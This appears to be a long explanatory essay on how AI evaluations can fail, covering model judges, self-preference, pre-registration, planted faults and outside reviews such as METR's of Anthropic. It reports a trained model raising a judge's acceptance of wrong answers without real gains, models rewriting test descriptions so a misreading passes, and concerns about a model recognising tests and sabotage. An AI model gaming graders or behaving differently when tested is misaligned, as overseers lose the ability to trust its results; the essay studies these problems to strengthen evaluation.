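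When Zhou trained the model with a reward for answers that all three judges accepted, the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The rate also rose for a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, from 56% to 85%, although it had no part in the reward. The model's accuracy did not change.

Some evidence also favors mixing families. Zhou cites work in which Lu and colleagues found that models check another family's solutions more reliably than their own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that a panel of five families usually improved accuracy and reduced favoritism, without eliminating it. Including good judges helped more than including different families. The panel's task was easier because nobody had trained the graded models to score well with it.

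A judge and the model it evaluates may also be linked through training data, even if they come from different companies. Pombal and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which judges favored models trained on data that the judge had generated. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises developers to reserve one model family for evaluation and keep it out of the systems they test, but warns that the bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping text.

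### A judge that commits to its own answer

The best remedy in Zhou's experiments changed the judge's procedure rather than its model family. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the candidate answer if uncertain, did little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases.

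A judge that truly works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions:

*F* ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy as a solver).

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, so if it judged independently, it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, which shows that the candidate answer was influencing what the judge presented as its own solution. The fix also replaced the judge's overall impression with a simple match between two answers, so the order of the steps may not explain all of the improvement.

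The same approach worked for Llama, which accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer first. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the method prevented false gains without producing real ones.

These conditions were favorable. The trained model had to answer with its reasoning suppressed and was right 20% of the time, while the judge, which began as the same model, could solve 93% of the problems. A company testing its strongest model usually has no judge with such a lead. In the programming tasks, requiring a commitment made the smallest judge worse, raising its gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge,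 and a larger judge did no better.

The method also needs answers that can be matched. Two sound research reports may share few sentences, and a judge cannot work out independently whether an agent told its user the truth. Zhou suggests having a judge commit to a scoring guide for open-ended work, but has not tested this.

Commitment also doesn't protect against a mistake that both models make for the same reason. If the tested model and the judge both misread a phrase in the question, they can independently reach the same wrong answer. The formula covers this case because the judge's accuracy on those questions would be low, but its average accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

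### Whether judges favor their own models

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own work more, but that much of this preference matched a real difference in quality. Harmful preference, in which a model favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks that the model did badly. This is awkward for an audit because a developer most needs to find errors on those tasks.

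One way around the difficulty is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for one of the Qwen models.

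Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so this measures how much the judges disagree with other models, not how accurate they are. Even so, ranks 1 to 8 add up to 36, while the average ranks the judges gave their own answers add up to only about 27.5. Whatever the correct order is, the eight judges therefore ranked their own answers about one position too high on average.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this bias. When Ansari and colleagues labeled every answer with the model that wrote it, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Anthropic's test for favoritism changed only the name on a transcript, so it would miss nearly all of an effect like this one. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from shared habits of style and reasoning. Shared beliefs could have the same effect, since a model that is wrong about a treatment may both recommend it and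 approve of the recommendation.

The size of the bias also depends on how it is measured. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale because it was a harsh scorer in general. A developer who compared only raw scores would have concluded that this judge was biased against itself.

Explicit criteria do not remove self-preference either. The bias in the medical rankings was 1.26 positions without the five scoring criteria, almost the same as with them. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on criteria that software can check exactly, such as whether a text contains commas or whether a program passes a particular test. They measured how often a judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion. They divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio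 of 1 means no favoritism.

On programming tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its high ratio reflects a small number of errors, concentrated in its judgments of its own work. This was partly because a strong model's mistakes are hard to judge, but the ratio was still about 14 among the hardest cases. On tests of following simple instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but few of the differences were statistically clear.

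Favoritism can change a benchmark result. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by people, GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, after correction for its general leniency. The two Llama judges were harder on their own outputs than on others'. These biases were measured against a majority vote of five models, which may itself contain errors.

The same data show a bias that crosses families. Two Llama judges and two Qwen judges overrated the smallest Gemma model by 3 to 5 points, about as much as the two larger Gemma models did. If a developer had replaced a Gemma judge with one of those four, the smallest model's scores would have stayed inflated.

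### How much of the preference is really uncertainty

Some of what researchers call self-preference may be chance, because a judge that could not solve a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge is favoring itself only if it chooses its own answer more often than it chooses the substitute.

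They applied this check to the methods of four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5%, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more. Other results remained significant, such as Gemma-2-9B favoring its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on a test of general helpfulness. The introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same percentage differently, so the figure is best read as meaning "most of it". The experiments used older models than the medical study did.

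This result shows that many judges don't favor their own answers, but it doesn't show that they are good auditors. For an audit, it matters little whether a judge accepts a wrong answer because the answer is its own or because the question is too hard, since a loop can exploit either error. The cause does affect the remedy, because switching to a judge from another family won't help if that judge finds the question just as hard.

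Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning reduces a judge's preference for its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful kind of preference. Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of a benefit after their correction, and Pombal and colleagues found none on simple instructions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training both influence the bias. It used three other models as the gold standard, so it would have missed a preference shared by all the models.

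One such preference may be for AI-written work in general. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which medical judges preferred AI-written answers to human ones, largely because of their length and language. Long answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A judge from any family could have this bias, and an audit without human work or human graders would not detect it.

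The research group Epoch AI instead holds models to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

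### When the model also writes the answer key

An independent judge cannot help much if the tested model has already put its mistake into the question or the official answer. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, models ranked slightly higher on texts they had written, even under an independent metric. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) shows how a mistaken belief can enter an answer key that looks objective.

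The researchers trained a small model to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote short programming tasks, each with a description and a program. The researchers ran each program to get the official answer, but this did not check whether the program did what the description asked. For a task that asks how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 7, 9 are at most 7, the right answer is 4, but this model's program would give 2. In the first round they checked, the official answers contained the misreading in all 431 tasks of this kind.

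On such a test, a model with the misreading would get full marks and a model that read the question correctly would fail. Training on these keys never raised the share of right answers above 3%. When a copy of the original model without the misreading wrote the programs for the keys, the share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the failure almost certain, since they had planted the mistake in the model's code. But the successful keys came from the same base model, so the absence of that particular error made them independent without a change of model family.

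Correct answer keys did not fix the model's choice of questions. Nearly all the tasks it wrote about "at most" included the limit itself in the list. After training on the correct keys, the model often made a new mistake when the limit was absent, counting the next number above it. A test made of the model's own questions would have shown only the improvement. The researchers then asked the model that still had the misreading to write tasks without the limit in the list, and it produced none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. The original model did so in 27% of its tasks.

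Both models also tended to rewrite the description instead, for example by adding that the cap itself does not count. That wording makes the misreading the correct answer, so an honest, independent grader will approve it.

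## What should an evaluation have to show before it is run?

If a model writes its own misreading into a test question, an honest grader cannot fix the question. To catch such faults before the results count, a developer can require the test to pass some checks. There is no settled standard for which checks to require. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, reports that AI evaluation lacks even a generally established protocol, apart from the leading developers' own practices. Researchers have proposed or used most of the useful checks separately.

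These checks are sometimes called "pre-runtime admissibility", but proposals for controlling agents use similar wording for something else. In those proposals, a gate allows or blocks an action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, before an agent takes it. The checks discussed here determine whether a test's results may count as evidence. A gate could work correctly for every action even if developers judged the agent by a worthless test.

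Checking a test before it is run helps because people examine it differently once they know the result. Developers have more reason to look for bugs after a disappointing score than after a good one.

### A claim that a result could refute

A test can be sound for one conclusion and useless for another, so the developer has to write down the intended conclusion before running the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a common chain of reasoning. People take a high benchmark score as evidence of general reasoning, then expect a product built on the model to do professional work, then expect human reviewers to improve that work. A good study may support each step, but together the studies support the final conclusion only if the findings of each one match the starting assumptions of the next. Reynolds compares neighboring steps on five points: the object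 tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

Vendors of AI tools for legal research skipped such a comparison when they advertised that their products' design eliminated hallucinations (invented content). Reynolds cites a later evaluation, planned in advance, that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

A usable claim specifies the five points and the results that would count against it. Suppose a developer claims that version 2 reveals another customer's data in less than 1% of customer-service conversations like last month's, when it has access to the order database. Experts will label 1,000 such conversations, drawn at random. If the true rate were exactly 1%, they would find 16 or more failures about 5% of the time, and four or fewer about 3% of the time. The developer can write down beforehand that 16 or more failures refute the claim, four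 or fewer support it, and anything in between leaves it open.

Data from real use needs the same treatment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California filed on disengagements, which occur when a car leaves automated mode. Companies chose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so the reports can't show whose cars are safer. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract" that states the conditions under which such data would support a comparison, including how many opportunities each system had to fail. A developer who uses incident reports to check a model-written test also needs to know how many opportunities the model had to fail. For example, if there were five incidents in a million sessions, but the incidents required internet access and the model had it in only 1,000 sessions,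 the rate in those sessions was one in 200.

A written claim stops a developer from deciding afterwards what the test was about, but the claim may still be trivial. If a model drafts the claim, it may also choose conditions in which it does well. Kalaitzidis addresses that problem with four steps for deriving a test from a capability.

### Filing the plan in advance

PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations. Its central idea is pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before they collect data so that readers can later compare the study with the plan. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice because researchers were reporting only the analyses that worked.

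The protocol has six phases, each divided into tasks. Carro and colleagues chose not to prescribe how to build new tests, with or without language models, so the last column of this table suggests how each task applies when a model has helped write the test.

| Task in PREP-Eval | What the evaluators do | Use with a model-written test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Purpose and objectives | State why they are evaluating, what they will measure and what would count as success | Settle the claim before a model proposes a definition |
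| 1.3 Situation assessment | List resources, constraints and risks | List the tested model's own contributions as a risk |
| 2.1–2.2 Choice of method | Review existing methods, then choose one and justify it | Explain why model-written items are better than the alternatives |
| 2.3 Analysis specification | Decide how to analyze the data | Fix the threshold and the treatment of crashed runs |
| 3.1–3.2 Plan and pre-registration | Circulate the plan for comment and deposit a dated copy | Keep a copy that the model cannot edit |
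| 4.1 Setup and pilots | Check the data, arrange the labeling and run trials | Try known cases, run a null test and measure the grader's errors |
| 4.2–4.3 Collection and preparation | Gather the full data and clean it | Review any cleaning code the model wrote and count the runs it discards |
| 5.1–5.3 Analysis | Carry out the planned analysis, estimate uncertainty and inspect unusual results | Inspect surprising successes as well as failures |
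| 6.1–6.4 Conclusions and review | Write the report and explain departures from the plan | Compare the final test with the filed one |

Evaluators may change the plan or explore the data if they record and explain the changes. They may also keep the plan private or show it only to a trusted reviewer, which is useful when the test items must stay secret.

Evaluators following the protocol state an evaluation's purpose separately from its technical objectives and specify an "estimator", the quantity the evaluation is supposed to produce. Carro and colleagues argue that even red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, should estimate risk from how likely and how harmful the problems are. An AI investigator can generate thousands of failures with little effort, and the number it finds depends heavily on how long it runs.

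Such a plan could include a record of which parts of the evaluation a model wrote. For the definition, items, software, grader, threshold and summary, the record would list any model and version that contributed, the instructions and earlier results that model saw, and the person who reviewed its work. Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Opus 4.6's repairs lacked this detail. With a full record, an auditor could score the model separately on items it wrote and items it did not, as Xu and colleagues did with their translation texts. The record alone would not show how large any bias was, and it would leave out ideas that a person took from a chatbot and wrote up as their own.

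Pre-registration has a similar limit because it commits evaluators to their plan even if the plan is bad. Evaluators can also run the study first and file the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public comment discourages this, since reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made to a finished study. Evaluators are probably more tempted to file late when an AI agent can run the whole test overnight. So far, the case for PREP-Eval rests mainly on experience in other fields. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies, none of which had followed it, and one hypothetical evaluation, so the examples do not show whether evaluations that follow it are more accurate.

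### Current checklists and official guidance

Most other checklists cover what evaluators should report. Model cards describe a system, while evaluation factsheets and evaluation cards describe how someone tested it. Carro and colleagues warn that a factsheet filled in after the evaluation can make questionable work look respectable. Basic documentation is also often missing. Carro and colleagues cite a review by Reuel and colleagues in which 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their published results.

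Some guidance applies before testing. Carro and colleagues mention Paskov and colleagues, who treat pre-registration as the gold standard for designing evaluations, and similar proposals for chemical and biological benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute says it uses pre-registration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. But Carro and colleagues say these sources give few details about how to pre-register an evaluation.

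Regulators have also begun to require evaluations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to state-of-the-art tests for the systemic risk being assessed, and requires them to use independent sources of information when designing those tests. A model's own list of dangers is hardly an independent source for a test of that model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has released evaluation programs and reports, and a Chinese standards committee has published safety-assessment requirements for companies that develop generative AI.

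### Planted faults

Before trusting a test, a developer can run it on cases whose correct result is known. Bad cases show how often the test misses a fault, and good cases show how often it raises a false alarm. The developer needs both, because a test that flags everything would catch every bad case.

A perfect result on a small trial proves less than it seems to. If a test misses a share *m* of faults, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent planted faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that remains plausible, by the usual 5% standard, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

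*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 30 planted faults, this gives 9.5%, so a test that has caught all 30 could still miss about one fault in ten. With 300 faults and no misses, the limit falls to about 1%.

| Planted faults | Highest plausible miss rate if the test misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

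By this standard, some of the reassuring trials described earlier are small. Bloom clearly distinguished nine models with planted behaviors from the ordinary model, but nine successes without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 28%. Anthropic's second search for security incidents recovered all four known ones, which by the same calculation would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. The formula also assumes that the planted faults are independent and typical of the real ones, so 300 variations on ten ideas provide much less information than 300 separate faults.

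The usual objection to planted faults is that a team won't plant or test for a failure it has never thought of. A test that misses planted faults is clearly unfit, but catching them all is weaker evidence that the test works, because it may still miss failures the team didn't imagine.

Developers can reduce this problem by planting faults taken from real incidents or invented by people who have not seen the test. They can also hide one kind of fault from whoever writes the test and see whether the test still catches it. Repeating this for each kind gives some indication of how well the test detects kinds of fault that nobody listed.

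A method that biologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure a list leaves out. Suppose one team lists 20 kinds and another lists 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so it may have found about half of all kinds. That would make about 30 in total, and the two teams have found 25 of them. But the calculation assumes that the teams worked independently. If both had asked the same model for ideas, they might have had 14 kinds in common. The estimated total would then be about 21, the number already found, and the list would look complete because both teams had missed the same kinds of failure.

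### Null runs

In a null run, the developer arranges the test so that the correct result is no effect. For a claim of improvement, the developer can use the null control described earlier, such as a loop with shuffled feedback. For a comparison between versions, the developer can submit the same system twice under different names. For a grader that measures how well answers fit their questions, the developer can shuffle the answers among the questions, which should produce low scores. Any substantial effect in these runs comes from something other than what the test is supposed to measure.

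*The Coin Economy* (Childs, 2026) describes a grader that hid a success. Childs had built it to measure whether a system that learned to predict one physical process could use that knowledge to predict another. Its scores showed essentially no transfer, and Childs believed this for about two weeks. But the score for a given target was exactly 1.64 whether the system had learned from a related process, an unrelated one or shuffled data, so the grader could not have been measuring transfer. After redesigning it, Childs tried it on two air pollutants that the same weather conditions disperse. The transferred model did about 98% as well as the target's own model.

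This is one developer's account of their own system, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its rule against AI-written work. The diagnostic is still sound, because a score that does not change when the supposed cause changes cannot measure that cause's effect. Childs also sensibly proposes counting a negative result as "unknown" unless the instrument has been shown to be capable of detecting the effect. This rule is especially useful in tests for dangerous abilities, where a broken test and a harmless model can produce the same score.

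Null runs reveal luck, leaked information and rewards for irrelevant features, but a test that correctly shows no effect in a null run can still measure the wrong ability when there is an effect to find.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate grader can badly misstate how often a rare failure happens. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and a grader catches 80% of the bad outputs but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 are bad and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The total is 278 flagged outputs, so the reported failure rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate.

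If *c* is the share of bad outputs that the grader catches, *f* the share of good ones that it flags and *r* the reported rate, then

true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, which recovers the true 1%. Progress would also be hard to see without the correction, because halving the true rate to 0.5% would lower the reported rate only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

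The correction needs accurate values of *c* and *f*. Suppose the developer estimated *f* from 300 known good outputs, of which the grader flagged six. The estimate would be 2%, as in the example, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Even if *c* were known exactly, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.6%. With 3,000 known good outputs and 60 flags, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to roughly 0.4–1.6%.

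The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having people read every flagged output. They would confirm 80 of the 278 as bad. Since the grader catches 80% of bad outputs, the developer would divide 80 by 0.8 and estimate 100 bad outputs in total. This method doesn't depend on *f*, but it still needs a good estimate of *c*, which flagged outputs alone can't provide.

Experts also need to measure the grader's error rates by labeling outputs from the final system, including some from any search that picked its best answers. A grader that developers checked on a system's early answers may do much worse after the system has trained against it. In one of Zhou's runs, training raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 65% to 91%. The trained model passed about 92% of the time but was right only 20% of the time. Correcting that pass rate with the 65% measured before training,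 and assuming that the judge's treatment of right answers had not changed, would give an estimated accuracy of 86%.

Developers also need separate expert labels for tuning a grader and for measuring its accuracy. They often rewrite a grader's instructions until it agrees with a set of expert labels, and its agreement with those labels then overstates its accuracy. Suppose 20 versions of the instructions were all 80% accurate and the developer tried each on the same 50 labeled cases. If their errors were independent, the best version would appear to be about 90% accurate. Overlapping errors would reduce the exaggeration, but developers would need fresh labels to measure by how much. PREP-Eval suggests a similar division for whole evaluations, in which developers specify in advance which tests will track progress and which will judge the final system. Separate labels don't protect against a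 mistake that the same experts made in both sets.

### Frozen versions and logged changes

These checks apply to one version of a test, so their results may no longer hold if someone later edits an item, the grader's instructions or the software. The developer needs to freeze the version that passed, number and explain every later change, and repeat any checks it could affect. With frozen copies, the developer can also rescore old and new systems to see how much of a difference in scores came from changes to the test.

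The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how much readers can learn from such a record. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, almost all unpublished. Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems. Epoch kept 48 of them private and used those for its scores. In November 2025, Epoch let models use ten times as much text because more models were reaching the old limit. It gave the change a new version number and reran some recent, high-performing models.

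In the log, Epoch also explains how it treated technical failures. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, network errors affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch sent those attempts straight to scoring, which usually meant they counted as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%, or one problem. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, its score would have been 19%. That is unlikely, but readers can work out the range only because Epoch reported the rule and the number of affected problems. In a test for a dangerous ability, the same rule would make a model look safer.

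Logging a change doesn't make it correct, and a log contains nothing about mistakes that have been in the test since its first version.

### Repairs that begin with failures

Some repairs to test items are individually correct but still make a score less accurate. This can happen when developers look for errors mainly in the items that a model failed.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model really answers 60 correctly. On ten of these, the official answer is wrong, so the model loses the point. On ten others, the model is wrong but the test accepts its answer. The score is 60 − 10 + 10 = 60, which happens to be right. The developer then reviews the 40 questions the model failed and corrects the ten wrong official answers, which raises the score to 70. Each correction was justified, but the score is now ten points too high because nobody reviewed the 60 questions the model passed.

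Reviewing both groups would avoid this. If the developer checked 20 questions from each, they would expect to find about five undeserved failures and three undeserved passes. Scaling those numbers up to the whole test would leave the estimate at about 60.

Tests for danger have the opposite bias, because developers are more likely to investigate alarms than reassuring results. Removing false alarms while ignoring missed dangers makes the model look safer. An agent that maintains its own tests has a similar bias if it investigates only when a test fails. Wang's robot agent found real bugs in its tests when it examined failures, but it had much less reason to investigate runs that passed because an object fell into the sink by accident.

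Epoch's log contains a mild case of unequal repair. In January 2026, Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade saved answers, but the other was in the problem statement, so models had to try again. Epoch gave the corrected problem only to models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it and gained credit that the weaker models had no chance to earn. This was a reasonable way to save effort, because one problem is worth only about two percentage points and the weaker models probably would have failed it. But the same rule could widen the gap between strong and weak models if it were applied to dozens of corrections.

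### The correction of FrontierMath

A much larger repair followed in June 2026. Childs says it raised one leading model's score from about a third to about three-quarters, although the model had not changed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports a rise that fits this description, from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The post takes these numbers from secondary sources and notes that they come from different reporting dates. Epoch AI's own announcement in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) does not confirm these two scores, but it reports that 42% of the original problems had errors, and that after the repair models generally scored higher and ranked similarly.

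The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains the 42%. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of the original 350 problems.

These counts also limit how much of the rise the correction can explain. A score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. The new version has 41. If the model's results on the sound problems stayed the same, the correction could have added at most the 12 repaired problems, giving 29 out of 41, or 71%. The correction could therefore explain nearly all of the reported rise, but only if GPT-5.5 failed every faulty problem before and solved every repaired one afterwards. More likely, the two runs also differed in luck or settings.

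AI played a substantial part in finding the errors. A May 11, 2026, notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The final share was higher than a third, so the search must have found more errors after that notice. Epoch's notices do not name the AI models or describe how people confirmed the corrections.

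Human reviewers had missed most of these faults. Mathematicians had checked every problem when it was new, and Epoch AI had arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 5% of problems. If the 5% and 42% figures count the same kind of error, the second reviewers caught only about an eighth of the errors. Random sampling ensures that reviewers look at both passed and failed items, but it doesn't help them recognize errors they would otherwise miss. Planting known errors in the sample would have shown how many the reviewers were missing.

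Even a balanced review would have raised most scores, so the general rise is not in itself a sign of one-sided repair. Epoch reviewed the benchmark as a whole, and many of its answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. When the answer key to such a question is wrong, a correct model almost always loses a point, while a mistaken model seldom gains one by happening to give the same wrong answer.

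Using AI in the review leaves one possible bias. A reviewing model that detects errors by solving a problem and comparing its answer with the key will miss an error when it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. A tested model related to the reviewer may make that mistake too and keep a point it did not earn. Epoch has not said how its reviewers worked, so it is unclear whether this happened. Mathematicians could check directly by solving a sample of the problems on which the tested models agreed with the key, without seeing the key or the models' answers.

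### When models change every month

Strict checks take time, and a developer may have a new model to test before the evaluators finish qualifying the test for the last one. Carro and colleagues accept that PREP-Eval doesn't suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work. They recommend it mainly where the results will serve as evidence, as in an audit or a high-stakes decision. Teams that already work in short cycles can make a light first pass through the planning phases, file the plan, revise it after comments and then run the full evaluation.

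Some of these checks take much more effort than others. Writing down the claim takes an hour or two. Once a test is automated, running it on 300 planted faults may take little more effort than running it on 30. Expert labeling takes the most time. If each label takes ten minutes, 300 labels take 50 hours, or five hours each for ten experts.

Much of this work also carries over from one model to the next. A new model does not change the items, the threshold or the software, so the planted faults and null runs need repeating only when someone changes the test, or when the model has learned enough about the test to behave differently in it. The grader does need a new check for each model, because each can make mistakes that the grader has never encountered. Experts should label a fresh sample of the new model's outputs every time, including outputs that the grader passed.

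A developer with only a day can still use an unqualified test to find problems, because a confirmed failure is real however poor the test was. The absence of failures is much harder to interpret, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview showed. The developer can publish a narrower claim, list the unfinished checks and limit the model's access until they are done.

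## Do outside evaluators make the finding independent?

A developer can plant faults, run null tests and file a plan without outside help. But it has a product to release and usually hopes for a good result, so legislators, critics and some developers want outsiders to check. Outsiders have less reason to hope for a pass, which reduces one source of error. They can still work from too narrow a list of dangers or rely on a judge that shares the tested model's mistakes.

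### Four kinds of independence

An evaluation can be independent of the developer in four respects:

- Organization: the developer does not employ, pay or control the people who reach the finding, and cannot stop them from publishing it.
- Data: the test items and other evidence do not come from the developer, and the tested model has not seen them.
- Grading model: any model judge makes different mistakes from the tested model and from the judge that guided development.
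- Definition of danger: someone other than the developer decides what counts as dangerous and how much of it is too much.

An auditing firm with no ties to the developer can still repeat the developer's error if it runs the developer's test, grades it with the developer's judge and applies the developer's threshold. In the invented example with ten kinds of situation, such a firm would also have found a failure rate of 1% after the repairs, when the true rate was 16.6%. The firm would have been honest, but its name on the report would have made the wrong figure more convincing.

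An outside evaluation is more informative if it could have reached a different result from the developer's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that the developer's test misses such a tendency 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 7%. If an outsider then runs a separate, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first's, a second clean result lowers it to about 2%. If the outsider only reads the developer's results, and so misses whatever the developer's test missed, the chance stays at about 7%.

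### METR's four reviews of Anthropic

The fullest evidence on how outside evaluation works in practice comes from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and its access differed greatly from one review to the next.

| Review | What Anthropic showed METR | What METR added | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
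| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other private material | Its own tests of the model | Very low but not negligible |
| May: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, monitoring results, an internal review and answers to questions | Its own tests of the model | Very low, though Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| October: misaligned models | The internal version of the risk report | A critique of the argument | Low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
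| November: automated research by models of July 2026 | The private report, internal scores, training data and interviews | Its own analysis of Anthropic's data | Low, though the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

For the March review, METR (2026) could draw on preliminary results from several of its unreleased tests. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehavior, and the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results, so METR suspected that similar behavior remained undiscovered. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

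### A finding that rested on 16 answers

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either.

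According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Opus 4.6 scored so near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that these benchmarks could no longer rule anything out or support the first step, so the finding rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%.

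Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic wrote to those five, then reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR considered the miscount a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

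Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers. Developers make the same mistake when they correct an answer key only where the model failed. If two of the other 11 people had also misread the question and were more worried than their answers suggested, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

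The survey's wording also favored one answer. Staff read that the survey was a main input on whether to rule out ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR rated the small sample a minor issue. It was more concerned that the answers were coarse and that staff may not be able to judge AI's effect on their work, a doubt raised by its own trials with software developers. That ranking seems right, since 160 answers to the same question would still have left the chance anywhere between zero and 50%. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%".

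METR also objected to the definition of the danger. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction of research would not have replaced researchers, but it could still greatly speed up AI progress and bring the same risks. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have covered that case.

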